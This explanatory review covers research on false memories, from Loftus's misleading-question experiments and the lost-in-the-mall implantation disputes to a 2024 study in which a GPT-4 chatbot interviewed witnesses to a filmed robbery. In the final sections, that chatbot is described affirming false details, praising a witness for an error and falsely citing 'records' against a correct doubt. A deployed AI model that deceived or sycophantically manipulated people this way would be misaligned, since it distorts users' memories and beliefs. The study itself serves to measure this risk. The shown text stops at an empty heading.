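# False memories from conversations with AI: the evidence, who is susceptible, and what protects people

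## What a false memory is and how researchers measure one

A false memory is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur, or that differs materially from what did. Psychologists have produced false memories in volunteers for half a century, usually by having them watch an event and then including false information in a question or written account about it. Since 2024, researchers have run the same kind of experiment with an AI chatbot asking the questions.

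The outcomes of such experiments vary considerably in size. People may misremember a detail of something they saw, such as the colour of a jacket. They may remember a whole event that never took place, as some adults did in the "lost in the mall" studies of invented childhood memories. Or they may believe that something happened without remembering it, which is strictly a changed belief rather than a memory. The rate of one outcome is a poor guide to the rates of the others. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, note that even different kinds of false memory correlate only very weakly with one another.

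### Remembering as reconstruction

Suggestion can work because people partly construct what they remember. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people fit each new experience into what they already know, and use that knowledge to rebuild the experience when they recall it. Errors can enter at any stage, and *Remembering what did not happen* (Leo, Bruno and Proietti, 2025) gives examples. At encoding, when the memory forms, people can confuse an imagined object with one they saw. During storage, other memories or lost sleep can interfere. At retrieval, a misleading cue can supply the wrong content.

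One explanation for false memories is that memory mainly serves to help people imagine the future. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, review brain-imaging work in which remembering past events and imagining future ones engage largely the same regions. They argue that people recombine pieces of memory to picture what might happen next, and that this flexibility also leads to distortion. This is a claim about evolution that no witness experiment tests directly, but it fits the fact that false memories occur in healthy people with normal memory.

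### One barn, three stages

The standard experiment has three stages: an event, some false information about it, and a test. For *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short videotape of a car accident. The students then answered ten questions, one of which was about the speed of a white sports car on a country road. For half of them, this question included the phrase "when it passed the barn", although there was no barn in the video. A week later, without seeing the tape again, all the students answered the question "Did you see a barn?" Of those who had read the false detail, 17.3 percent said yes, compared with 2.7 percent of the others.

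A question like this, which assumes a false detail while asking about something else, is called a misleading question. Loftus proposed that a listener treats the presupposed object as a reference to something already in memory and may add it if nothing is there. Because the listener is focused on the car's speed, they don't check whether there was a barn. The resulting rise in errors is called the misinformation effect.

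In a well-known experiment that preceded the barn study, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other gave an average estimate of 40.8 miles per hour, and those who read "contacted" gave 31.8. The averages for "collided", "bumped" and "hit" fell in between. The estimates hardly depended on the true speeds, averaging 37.7 miles per hour for a staged collision at 20 miles per hour and 36.1 for one at 40.

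Loftus and Palmer noted that the verb could have changed the students' answers in this first experiment without changing their memory of the crash. A student wavering between 30 and 40 mph might have let the verb decide. So they ran a second experiment, showing one film to 150 new students. Fifty were asked about speed with the verb "smashed", fifty with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed.

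Nobody had mentioned glass, so the students could not have been repeating a word from the questionnaire. The higher speed estimates did not fully explain the result either. Among students who gave similar speeds, the "smashed" group still said yes more often, by about 12 percentage points on average. Loftus and Palmer took this as a sign that the verb had merged with the students' memory of the film and made them remember the accident as worse than it was. But a ticked box is weak evidence for that, because a student who had come to think of the crash as violent could infer that there must have been glass and tick yes without picturing any.

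Loftus's 1975 experiments ruled out some of the simpler explanations for false memories. In one, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question that mentioned either four demonstrators or twelve. A week later, students who had read "four" recalled 6.40 people on average, and those who had read "twelve" recalled 8.85. Some students had just repeated the number from the questionnaire, but the gap remained when Loftus removed them (6.67 against 8.50). Another experiment tested whether merely mentioning an absent object was enough. Some students were asked directly whether they had seen an object, such as a school bus. Others were asked questions that presupposed it, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the bus. A week later, 15.6 percent of answers from the first group were false "yes" answers, compared with 29.2 percent from the second and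 8.4 percent from students who had been asked neither kind of question. Presupposing the object had a larger effect than mentioning it, though mentioning it may also have a small effect (the difference between 15.6 and 8.4 percent was not statistically significant).

### Four accounts of why suggestion works

Loftus's early view was that new information enters the old memory and changes it. To test this, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun that knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw the car at a stop sign and half at a yield sign. A later question mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. About twenty minutes afterwards, the students had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of the students whose question named the right sign, 75 percent chose correctly, compared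 with 41 percent of those whose question named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the misleading question had drawn students toward the false sign rather than merely making them forget the real one.

If the suggested sign has overwritten the original in memory, no hint, warning or test should bring the original back, and misled people should do worse than others even when the false detail is not among the answer choices. Loftus, Miller and Burns allowed for a second possibility, that both versions survive and people report the newer, stronger one. If so, the right cue can recover the original, and the relative strength of the two versions determines the answer. Another of their experiments, with 648 students, fits the prediction about relative strength. The misleading question reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test, when memory of the slides had faded and the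 question was fresh, than when it came straight after the slides.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made the sharpest attack on the overwriting theory in 1985. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) explain it using the example of Mike, a witness who saw a robber steal a hammer and later heard about a screwdriver. If Mike is asked to choose between the two, he may well get it wrong. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead offered a choice between a hammer and a wrench. If the suggestion had erased the memory of the hammer, misled witnesses would have had to guess, and would have scored lower than the others. Both groups scored the same, so McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no need to assume any damage to memory. In later experiments, misled people were as accurate as the others on this test but answered more slowly, which hints at some interference that accuracy scores don't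 capture.

One possible explanation for the errors is that many witnesses never take in the tool, or have forgotten it by the time of the test, so they have no memory to contradict the suggestion that it was a screwdriver. If so, the errors should come mostly from people with no memory of the detail, and anything that weakens the first impression should raise the error rate. Brassil and colleagues report that witnesses do accept more misinformation when their attention was divided or the scene was crowded with things to see. Witnesses also forget details over time. In the Datsun experiments, students who had read nothing about a sign chose correctly up to 87 percent of the time right after the slides, but their accuracy fell to chance within two days.

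Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021) write in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* that the explanation with the most support today is confusion about sources. Source monitoring means judging where a remembered detail came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of working out whether one has taken one's medication or only thought about taking it. Mike did hear about a screwdriver, but he wrongly thinks he saw it. If this explanation is right, people should make fewer errors when they have reason to consider where each detail came from. Brassil and colleagues cite experiments in which drawing attention to the misinformation reduced the effect, whether this was done when people met the false detail or at the final test.

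A related idea, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store an exact record of an event and a separate record of its gist. Someone who saw a screwdriver might store "screwdriver" as the exact record and "some sort of tool" as the gist. A later suggestion that it was a spanner contradicts the exact record but fits the gist, so it should be easier to accept than a false detail that fits neither.

These accounts overlap. Competition describes what is stored, source confusion describes how a person chooses from it, and a gap in the original memory may explain one witness's error but not another's. Pure overwriting is the weakest as a general explanation, because warnings given after the false information often help, and they could not if the original memory were gone. Some brain evidence also counts against it. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* describes an experiment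 by Shao and colleagues in which the hippocampus, a structure central to remembering events, held distinct traces of the scene and of the false summary. This matters in practice because a witness whose original memory survives can still be helped after a bad interview.

### What a "yes" can mean

A student who ticks "yes" to the barn could be doing so for any of four reasons, and the tick doesn't show which. The student might picture a barn beside the road, which is recollection, or feel sure there was one without picturing it, which is belief without recollection. The student might also have no idea and guess, or remember an empty roadside but say yes because the questioner seemed to know, which is compliance.

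Researchers measure belief and recollection separately by asking people how sure they are that an event happened and whether they remember it happening. They may also ask for a description and have independent readers code it. The distinction is old in memory research. Pendleton and Clayton illustrate it with the difference between knowing that Paris is the capital of France and remembering the moment of learning it. Separating the two can drastically change the reported rate of false memories. In a 2015 experiment on memories of a crime that never took place, the researchers counted 70 percent of participants as having formed a false memory. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, report that a re-analysis with different criteria classed 26 percent as having false memories and 43 percent as having false beliefs.

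Researchers can detect guessing from confidence ratings and, above all, from the answers of people who received no suggestion. Compliance is harder to detect. Loftus, Miller and Burns told 90 participants after the test what the experiment had been about, then asked which sign they had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. This gave anyone who had knowingly gone along with the suggestion a chance to say so. Of the 17 misled participants who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12 percent) got both answers right. The group was small, however, and answering at random would have given about 17 percent.

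Other experiments have found much more compliance. Szpitalak and Polczyk describe one in which many participants who had given the false answer could correctly say, once they knew the experiment's purpose, what the film had shown and what the later text had claimed. In another, some people gave the false answer with both sources open in front of them, so they can hardly have misremembered. Szpitalak and Polczyk suspect that such people distrust their own memories and defer to the other source, which is reasonable if they assume that experimenters tell the truth. It seems safest to treat any rate from a plain yes-or-no test as a mixture of false memory and compliance, in proportions that can't be determined from the test alone. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of several studies of jurors, describes a similar shift in theory, away from treating reports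 of false memories as a single outcome.

### Subtracting the baseline

People make mistakes about things nobody has suggested to them. The basic measure therefore compares two rates on the critical items, which are the test questions about the falsely suggested details:

misinformation effect = error rate after suggestion − baseline

The baseline is the rate at which people who received no suggestion endorse the same false details. Subtracting it from the rate among people who received the suggestion shows how much error the suggestion added. In an invented example, one interviewer suggests that a robber wore gloves, and 40 of 100 witnesses later report gloves. Among witnesses who heard no suggestion, 30 of 100 report gloves, because robbers in films wear them, so the suggestion added 10 percentage points of error. Another interviewer suggests a red hat, and 25 of 100 witnesses report one,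 compared with 5 of 100 who heard no suggestion. The second interviewer added 20 percentage points of error, twice as much as the first, even though fewer witnesses reported the hat than the gloves.

Real items vary just as widely. These are the five absent objects from Loftus's experiment with direct and presupposing questions, with the percentage of students who said a week later that they had seen each one:

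| Object not in the film | No suggestion | After a false presupposition | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Center line on the road | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 54 | 28 |
| Barn | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Average | 8.4 | 29.2 | 20.8 |

By raw rates, the woman with the carriage was more than twice as easy to suggest as the truck. Most of that gap existed before anyone suggested anything, because the film showed a man pushing a carriage.

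Baselines also differ between groups of people. Older adults accept more misinformation than younger ones, but *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* points out that they also do worse on control items, so a raw comparison exaggerates how much more suggestible they are. The same caution applies to AI studies, including the one that produced the best-known figure so far. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a false-memory rate of 36.4 percent with a chatbot interviewer, against a baseline of 10.8 percent.

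Subtracting the errors people would have made anyway still leaves compliant answers, beliefs without recollection and guesses steered by the suggestion mixed in with the false memories, because suggestion increases all of them.

### Terms from AI

In the newer experiments, a chatbot delivers the false information in the second stage. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can reply to almost any message. A generative chatbot uses an LLM to write its replies, while a pre-scripted chatbot asks fixed questions and does not react to the answers. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, including any standing instructions about how to behave.

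Two known faults of these models matter for memory. One is hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, so a chatbot can introduce a wrong detail that nobody planned. The other is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so a chatbot may confirm a wrong detail that the user introduced.

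## Experiments with human interviewers

Human interviewers can also introduce a wrong detail or approve a wrong answer, so any claim about AI should be compared with the rates of false memory that they produce. In the most ambitious experiments, psychologists went beyond details such as barns and road signs and tried to make adults remember a whole event that never happened, usually one from childhood, which they call memory implantation.

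### Lost in the mall

The work grew out of a bitter dispute between memory researchers and clinicians, known as the "memory wars". In the early 1990s, the researchers feared that some therapists were unwittingly planting memories of childhood abuse in their clients. Experiments with misleading questions could not settle the dispute, because they had only changed details of events people had really seen.

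In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to implant a memory of an entire event. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes their method. A parent or adult sibling of each of the 24 participants supplied three true stories from when the participant was between four and six, and told the researchers where the family used to shop and who usually came along. The researchers used these details to write a fourth story, in which the participant, aged about five, was lost in a mall or department store for a long time until an elderly woman found the child crying and helped reunite the family. The relative confirmed that this had not happened.

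The participants received four stories in a booklet and wrote down what they remembered of each, or that they remembered nothing. One to two weeks later, an interviewer asked them for as much detail as possible, including anything they had left out of the booklet. A second interview followed after another week or two. The researchers revealed that one of the stories was false only after the second interview.

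Six of the 24 participants (25 percent) reported at least a partial memory of being lost. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" and said they could not estimate how many people could be misled in this way. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 45 percent. They also didn't explain how they distinguished a partial memory from no memory.

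Much of the procedure's influence comes from attributing the false story to a relative. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that participants have no reason to think a family member would mislead them, especially when nothing is at stake. The false story is more credible because it follows true ones. It also provides a plot with a setting, feelings and a happy ending, so even someone who was never lost can fill in the rest.

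### The Irish replication

*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated, with 123 participants in Ireland, a study of 24 people that had been cited in textbooks and courtrooms for nearly three decades. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance. They kept the original booklet, the two interviews and the intervals between them, but held the interviews by video call. The interviewers, who did not know the participants, were friendly, asked open questions, and encouraged anyone who remembered nothing to keep thinking and to imagine how the event might have gone.

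Two coders read each transcript, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a partial memory if the participant remembered any element of the event, and a full memory if the participant substantially remembered it. Speculation alone did not count. Fifteen percent of participants had a false memory at the booklet stage, 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second (27 percent partial and 8 percent full).

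Unlike Loftus and Pickrell, Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants themselves, before revealing the deception, whether they remembered the event. Only 14 percent said yes. The most common result of the most famous implantation procedure was a changed belief, with 52 percent saying that they didn't remember the event but believed it had happened.

The interviews also did not cause all of the memories. Of the 17 people who said at the end that they remembered being lost, eight had already described a memory in the booklet, before any interviewer had spoken to them. Another ten people described a memory in the booklet but said at the end that they did not remember the event.

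The false memories were weaker than real ones. People whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated the clarity of their memories at an average of 3.2 out of 10 for the mall and 6.1 for the true events. They were also less willing to testify in court about the mall than about the true events. When the researchers disclosed that one story was invented, 85 percent of all participants identified it. That figure probably overstates their insight, since many of the true stories were familiar family anecdotes and participants could find the fake by elimination.

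Outsiders had more trouble judging the interviews. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from 111 of them to 1,006 mock jurors, who judged that the speaker remembered the mall event in 39 percent of cases, although only 12 percent of the speakers had said they did. Even when a speaker had reported neither a memory of the event nor a belief in it, the jurors answered 58 percent of the time that it had really happened. However, nobody had warned them that some of the events might be false, and they heard no cross-examination.

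### Eight experiments combined

By the time of the replication, other psychologists had implanted memories of hot-air balloon rides, animal attacks and spilled punch at a wedding. They reported rates from 0 to 65 percent, partly because each team defined a false memory differently. To address this, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) collected the original transcripts and coded them all in the same way for *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. A mega-analysis pools individual records instead of combining published averages, as a meta-analysis usually does.

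The eight experiments had 423 participants, nearly all of them students. To count as having a false memory, a participant had to accept the event at least moderately, describe some mental image of it, and add something that the suggestion had not contained. By this standard, 30.4 percent of participants had a false memory: 22 percent had a "full" or "robust" one, with more imagery and elaboration, and 8.5 percent had a partial one. Another 23 percent accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not meet the standard. About 10 percent gave accounts that read like vivid memories but then said that they did not remember the event, so a coder could easily misclassify them.

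Scoboria and colleagues then compared versions of the procedure:

| Feature of the procedure | False memories with it (%) | False memories without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in the suggestion, such as a real teacher's name | 39.6 | 24.0 |
| Guided imagining of the event | 37.3 | 19.0 |
| Doctored photograph of the event | 25.9 | 33.6 |
| Personal details and imagining, with no photograph | 46.1 | 26.3 |

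One of the eight experiments compared doctored photographs with written descriptions directly, and it also found fewer false memories with the photographs. The paper suggested that a picture fixes how the event looked, which leaves people less room to imagine a version that feels like their own.

Other differences between the experiments could explain some of the associations in the table between features and rates. The 46.1 percent comes from 89 people in three experiments, and all the photographs showed the same event, a balloon ride. The 30.4 percent is not a ceiling or a typical rate, because some of the pooled conditions were controls that the researchers expected to produce few false memories. Scoboria and colleagues also could not include four older experiments whose transcripts no longer existed. The average rate in these was 39.5 percent by those experiments' own definitions of a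 false memory.

The event matters too. The rate of 0 percent came from an attempt to implant a memory of a childhood enema, which most people would find implausible. But a sibling conducted those interviews instead of a trained researcher, so the event may not be the only reason the attempt failed. People can also form false memories of unusual events. Drouin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ira Hyman and colleagues in which 51 students heard about improbable mishaps, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered the false event at the first interview, but about a quarter did by the third.

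### False memories of a crime

The 70 percent rate mentioned earlier, the highest of the well-known rates, comes from Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter's *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2015). Shaw and Porter told 30 students that they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon between the ages of 11 and 14, and that the police had become involved. They told another 30 that they had experienced an emotional event that was not a crime, such as a dog attack. Each student had three interviews about a week apart. According to Drouin and colleagues, the interviewers applied social pressure, left long pauses, acted as if they knew more than they had said, presented supposedly incontrovertible evidence and guided the students in picturing the scene.

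A student could meet Shaw and Porter's criteria for a false memory without remembering anything. The student had to give at least ten details that the interviewer had not supplied, and had to say afterwards that they had believed the event happened. Someone who accepted the accusation and tried to work out how it must have gone could do both.

Kimberley Wade and two colleagues tested this by having new judges recode the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's own scheme, the judges again found a rate of 70 percent, so careless reading did not explain the original result. Under two established schemes that separate memory from belief, the rate fell to 30 and 26 percent. Laypeople tended to agree with the stricter schemes. In one test, they rated their confidence that the student was remembering at about 66 out of 100 for accounts the judges had classed as memories, and at 17 for accounts the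 judges had reclassified as the equivalent of beliefs.

The lower rates are close to those from other implantation experiments. They are still alarming, because at least a quarter of these students appeared to remember committing a crime that their parents said never happened. The larger group who only came to believe they had committed the crime is also a concern for police work, since a suspect convinced of their own guilt might well confess.

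### The dispute over full memories

The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews have argued for years that headline rates are misleading. In their 2016 review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, they calculated that implantation produced some recollection in 47 percent of participants on average, but a full memory in only 15 percent.

Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher and that it is dangerous to treat an average from a few short, low-pressure interviews as an upper limit. Scoboria and colleagues objected to averaging across experiments with such different conditions. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Andrews and Brewin answered that the figures for the two strongest categories in the mega-analysis, then unpublished, were 11 and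 9 percent, not far from their own 15. In the accepted version those categories add up to 22 percent. The two camps do differ, but by much less than the tone of the exchange suggests, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a partial memory should count.

The argument resumed when Murphy and colleagues made their transcripts public. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin checked the 43 accounts that the Irish coders had classed as false memories for six core details of the invented story: being lost for a long time, crying, the mall or large shop, the elderly woman, the reunion with the family, and the child's age. On average, participants explicitly recalled fewer than two. Twenty percent of those classed as having a full memory and 58 percent of those classed as having a partial one did not recall being lost.

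Half of the 43 also described experiences that may have been real. Andrews and Brewin quote one of them in their Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*: "But me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence." After excluding potentially true experiences, requiring a minimum of core details and considering what participants said about their own memories, they put the rate at 4 percent.

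The same 123 people therefore yield very different figures:

| How the false memory was counted | Share of participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Coders found at least a partial memory | 35 |
| Coders found a full memory | 8 |
| Participants said they remembered the event | 14 |
| Participants said they believed it but did not remember it | 52 |
| Andrews and Brewin's combined criteria | 4 |

Critics of the 4 percent figure think it rules out genuine false memories. Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, argue that because people reconstruct what they remember, a false memory will contain pieces of real experience, and these don't make the memory true. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to counting details at all. Drouin and colleagues summarise their case: the method gives the child's age as much weight as the fact of being lost, although none of the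 participants with full memories mentioned their age. Neither side's coding is very reliable. Szojka and colleagues note that agreement between coders was as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8.

Andrews and Brewin make a stronger case that some of the reported memories may be of real experiences. The lost-in-the-mall procedure has no baseline group and relies on a relative's memory to rule this out. Murphy and colleagues turned away 63 further volunteers because their relatives thought they might once have been lost in a shopping centre. That is about a third of everyone who started, so some of those who stayed had probably been lost without their relative knowing or remembering. As a check, Murphy and colleagues looked for people who reported the memory in the booklet, again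 at the end, and still after learning of the deception. They found three, and removing them lowers the rate only from 35 to 33 percent. But this check would miss anyone who had really been lost and gave up the memory when told that the story was invented.

The participants' own answers seem the best guide to what the procedure did. The 35 percent includes people who recalled only a fragment and would not have called it a memory. The 4 percent leaves out people who combined the suggestion with a real experience, and confusion about sources would be expected to produce such combinations. The 14 percent who said they remembered is a reasonable middle figure, though it may include a few true memories and some answers given out of compliance. The 52 percent who believed without remembering also matter. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that people who come to believe they had a good or bad childhood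 experience with a food change what they intend to eat, whether or not they remember it.

Researchers also disagree about how far these rates apply outside the laboratory. Szojka and colleagues think the rates exaggerate the risk of false memories of child sexual abuse, because children who have not been abused have no script for it, victims are often reluctant to speak, and investigators and courts scrutinise the claims. Wade and colleagues think laboratory rates may be too low, because real cases can involve stronger influences. Scoboria and colleagues make a similar point about therapy, where suggestion can last far longer than two or three interviews. Both positions are plausible for different settings, but neither is based on a rate measured in real cases.

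### Repetition and forced guesses

False memories often become more common from one session to the next. Besides the rise from 15 to 35 percent in Ireland, Drouin and colleagues report increases from 0 to 20 percent for invented events such as a night in hospital, from 35 to 50 percent for a balloon ride shown in a doctored photograph, and from 20 to 40 percent for a ride on a Viking ship. Loftus and Pickrell found no increase. Murphy and colleagues suspect that their own interviewers' emphasis on imagining explains the difference.

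According to Szojka and colleagues, adults and children can recall real events accurately over several interviews, but errors increase when an interviewer combines repetition with suggestion. The implantation experiments can't separate these influences, since participants also had weeks to think about the false story on their own.

Maria Zaragoza, one of the psychologists who had challenged the overwriting theory, isolated the effect of repetition in experiments that distort people's memory of details from an event they witnessed. For *Repeated Exposure to Suggestion and the Creation of False Memories* (1996), she and Karen Mitchell showed people a video of a crime, then suggested some false details once and others three times. People were more likely to claim that they had seen the details suggested three times, and were more confident about it. In a companion paper from the same year, Mitchell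 and Zaragoza found that repetition had a larger effect when its context varied. The source of a false detail is harder to identify when someone has encountered it in several settings than when they have encountered it repeatedly in one.

An interviewer can also produce a false memory without supplying the false detail. In *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation*, Jennifer Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) asked children and college students about things that had not happened in a film they had just watched, and required some of them to answer every question even if they had to guess. A week later, participants of all ages remembered some of their own inventions as part of the film, children more often than students. They had known they were guessing when they answered, but they forgot this sooner than they forgot the guesses.

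### Confirmatory feedback

Confirmatory feedback means telling a witness that an answer was right, whether or not it was. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, added it to the forced-guessing procedure. Participants watched a film clip and then had to answer questions, some of them about events that were not in the clip. For example, they had to say where a character was bleeding after a fall, although the film showed no blood. The interviewer told each participant that some of their made-up answers were correct and only acknowledged the others. Because every participant received both kinds of reply, differences between people could not explain the result.

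A week later, participants had false memories even of answers that the interviewer had only acknowledged, so being forced to guess was enough to produce some false memories. The interviewer's approval made false memories more common and increased people's confidence in them. It also made participants more likely to mention the invented events when they described the film freely one to two months after the interview. This last result is hard to attribute to compliance, because nobody was asking about the invented events at that point. But participants may have believed the events happened without remembering them, since a person who has heard from an apparent expert that the character's knee was bleeding has some reason to include it.

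Feedback can also change people's confidence in their memories. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, showed participants a security video of a gunman, then asked them to pick him out from a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 participants in the analysis picked an innocent man. Some of them then heard that they had identified the suspect. Compared with people who received no feedback, they recalled having been more certain when they chose and having had a better view of the gunman. If a court relied on such a witness's confidence, it would be relying partly on the interviewer's feedback.

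### Other witnesses

People who have seen the same event often discuss it before anyone interviews them. In *Memory Conformity*, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different versions of a film, which they believed were the same. Each version showed the event from a different angle and included details the other person could not have seen. Some pairs then discussed the film, and everyone was tested alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71 percent reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner.

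These details were true in the partner's version, unlike an invented barn, and it can be sensible to trust someone who was also there. Some participants may have knowingly reported what their partner saw, and others may have come to think they saw it themselves. Either way, an investigator who hears the same detail from both will wrongly treat it as independent confirmation.

*Comparing Methods of Encountering Post-Event Information* (Helen Paterson and Richard Kemp, 2006) compared leading questions with other sources of false information. Participants watched a video of a crime and then received false information through leading questions, a media report, a discussion with another witness, or a second-hand account of what another witness had said. Information from a fellow witness had an especially strong effect, even when it came second-hand. People could be misled without a conversation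 if they thought the detail came from someone who had been there.

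## An experiment with a chatbot that questions witnesses

Human interviewers can distort a witness's memory by asking questions that assume a false detail and by approving wrong answers. A chatbot that interviews witnesses can do both, and Chan and colleagues combined the two in August 2024, in the experiment that began this line of research. Most of the team worked at the Media Lab, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Loftus was a co-author, and the method closely follows her experiments of the 1970s. Earlier research on machines and false memories had mostly dealt with faked media. But Chan and colleagues cite one experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test and influenced them about as much as a human did.

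### One robbery, four groups

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent security-camera recording of an armed robbery at a store. The recording lasted two and a half minutes, and participants could not pause it. As a cover story, the researchers said they were studying what happens when people view video coverage of a crime. The participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes, which put a gap between the video and the next stage of the experiment.

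The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four groups of 50. The first group had no interview, and its errors provide the baseline. The second answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey. The third got the same questions from a pre-scripted chatbot, and the fourth got them from a generative chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to comment on their answers. The researchers introduced both chatbots as AI police chatbots.

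Five of the 25 questions were misleading. Each contained a false detail: that the robbers came by car (they had walked), that one of them brandished a knife, that the cash went into a backpack, that a robber wore a brown hoodie, or that a robber had a tattoo. As with Loftus's barn, each false detail appeared in a question about something else. For instance, the tattoo was mentioned in a question about whether a customer got down on the ground when "the robber with the tattoo" made threats.

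After another short break, everyone took the same memory test. Five of its 25 questions were directly about the false details, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the test again.

The generative chatbot asked fixed questions and generated only its comments on the answers. MIT News quotes a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn that wrongly attributes the chatbot's power to its ability to base each question on the previous answers.

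### The getaway car and the tattoo

Chan and colleagues had told GPT-4 to say that an answer agreed with the evidence if the witness answered an ordinary question correctly or gave the false answer to one of the five misleading questions. If the witness gave the opposite answer, GPT-4 was to cite the evidence or other witnesses against it. Many comments also added details about the event or stressed the importance of what the witness had said. The software varied these additions at random to make the conversation feel less repetitive.

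In one exchange, the chatbot asked whether there had been a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although there was no car. The participant said yes, which strictly answered only the question about the camera. The chatbot said this was correct and repeated the premise, including the car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, that this could help to catch them, and that the witness's attention to detail was "commendable". By then the chatbot had mentioned the nonexistent car three times and explained why it mattered, whereas the survey mentioned it only once.

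Another participant typed that they weren't sure there was a robber with a tattoo, which was a sound doubt. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". It said the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the memory test, the same participant reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues explain their results partly by sycophancy. That fits the first exchange, in which the chatbot praised a witness for an error, but not the second, in which a sycophantic model would have agreed that there was probably no tattoo. There, the chatbot acted more like the interviewers in Shaw and Porter's crime experiment, who claimed to have evidence that contradicted the student. The published averages combine cases where the chatbot approved wrong answers with cases where it challenged right ones, so how much each contributed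 is unknown.

The chatbot may also have gained credibility from the other 20 questions, where it was instructed to approve correct answers. A witness who had just heard accurate feedback about the cashier or the ATM had some reason to trust the next comment. The true stories in the mall booklet made the false one more believable in the same way.

### What 36.4 percent refers to

The generative chatbot group had the most false memories on the day of the video, with an average of 1.82 out of five:

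| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence score, same day | Confidence score, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The generative chatbot group's same-day average of false memories is 3.4 times the baseline and 1.7 times the survey group's. Chan and colleagues had registered in advance their prediction that the generative chatbot would produce more false memories than either the survey or the pre-scripted chatbot, and both differences were statistically significant. The pre-scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably.

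News reports usually quote a figure of 36.4 percent, which is 1.82 divided by five. This is the share of answers to the critical items that were false, not the share of people who formed a false memory. The paper describes it both ways, with "36.4% of users' responses" in the abstract and "36.4% of users" in the results. The MIT Media Lab's project page describes it correctly. In a Bloomberg column, *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it* (2025), Flam writes that about a third of the participants who were asked misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. But the figure pools five details, and the rate for the car alone could be well above or below it. The figure also covers only the people who talked to the generative chatbot. Two other groups answered the same misleading questions and had lower rates.

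At least two-thirds of the group must have accepted one or more false details. On average, people accepted 1.82 of the five, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 1.24. If only 36.4 percent had accepted any, they would all have had to accept all five to produce that average, and the standard deviation would have been about 2.4. By the same arithmetic, between 28 and 42 percent of the people who had no interview accepted at least one false detail.

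Subtracting the baseline of 10.8 percent leaves 25.6 percentage points for the generative chatbot, 16.0 for the pre-scripted one and 10.8 for the survey.

### The comparison after a week

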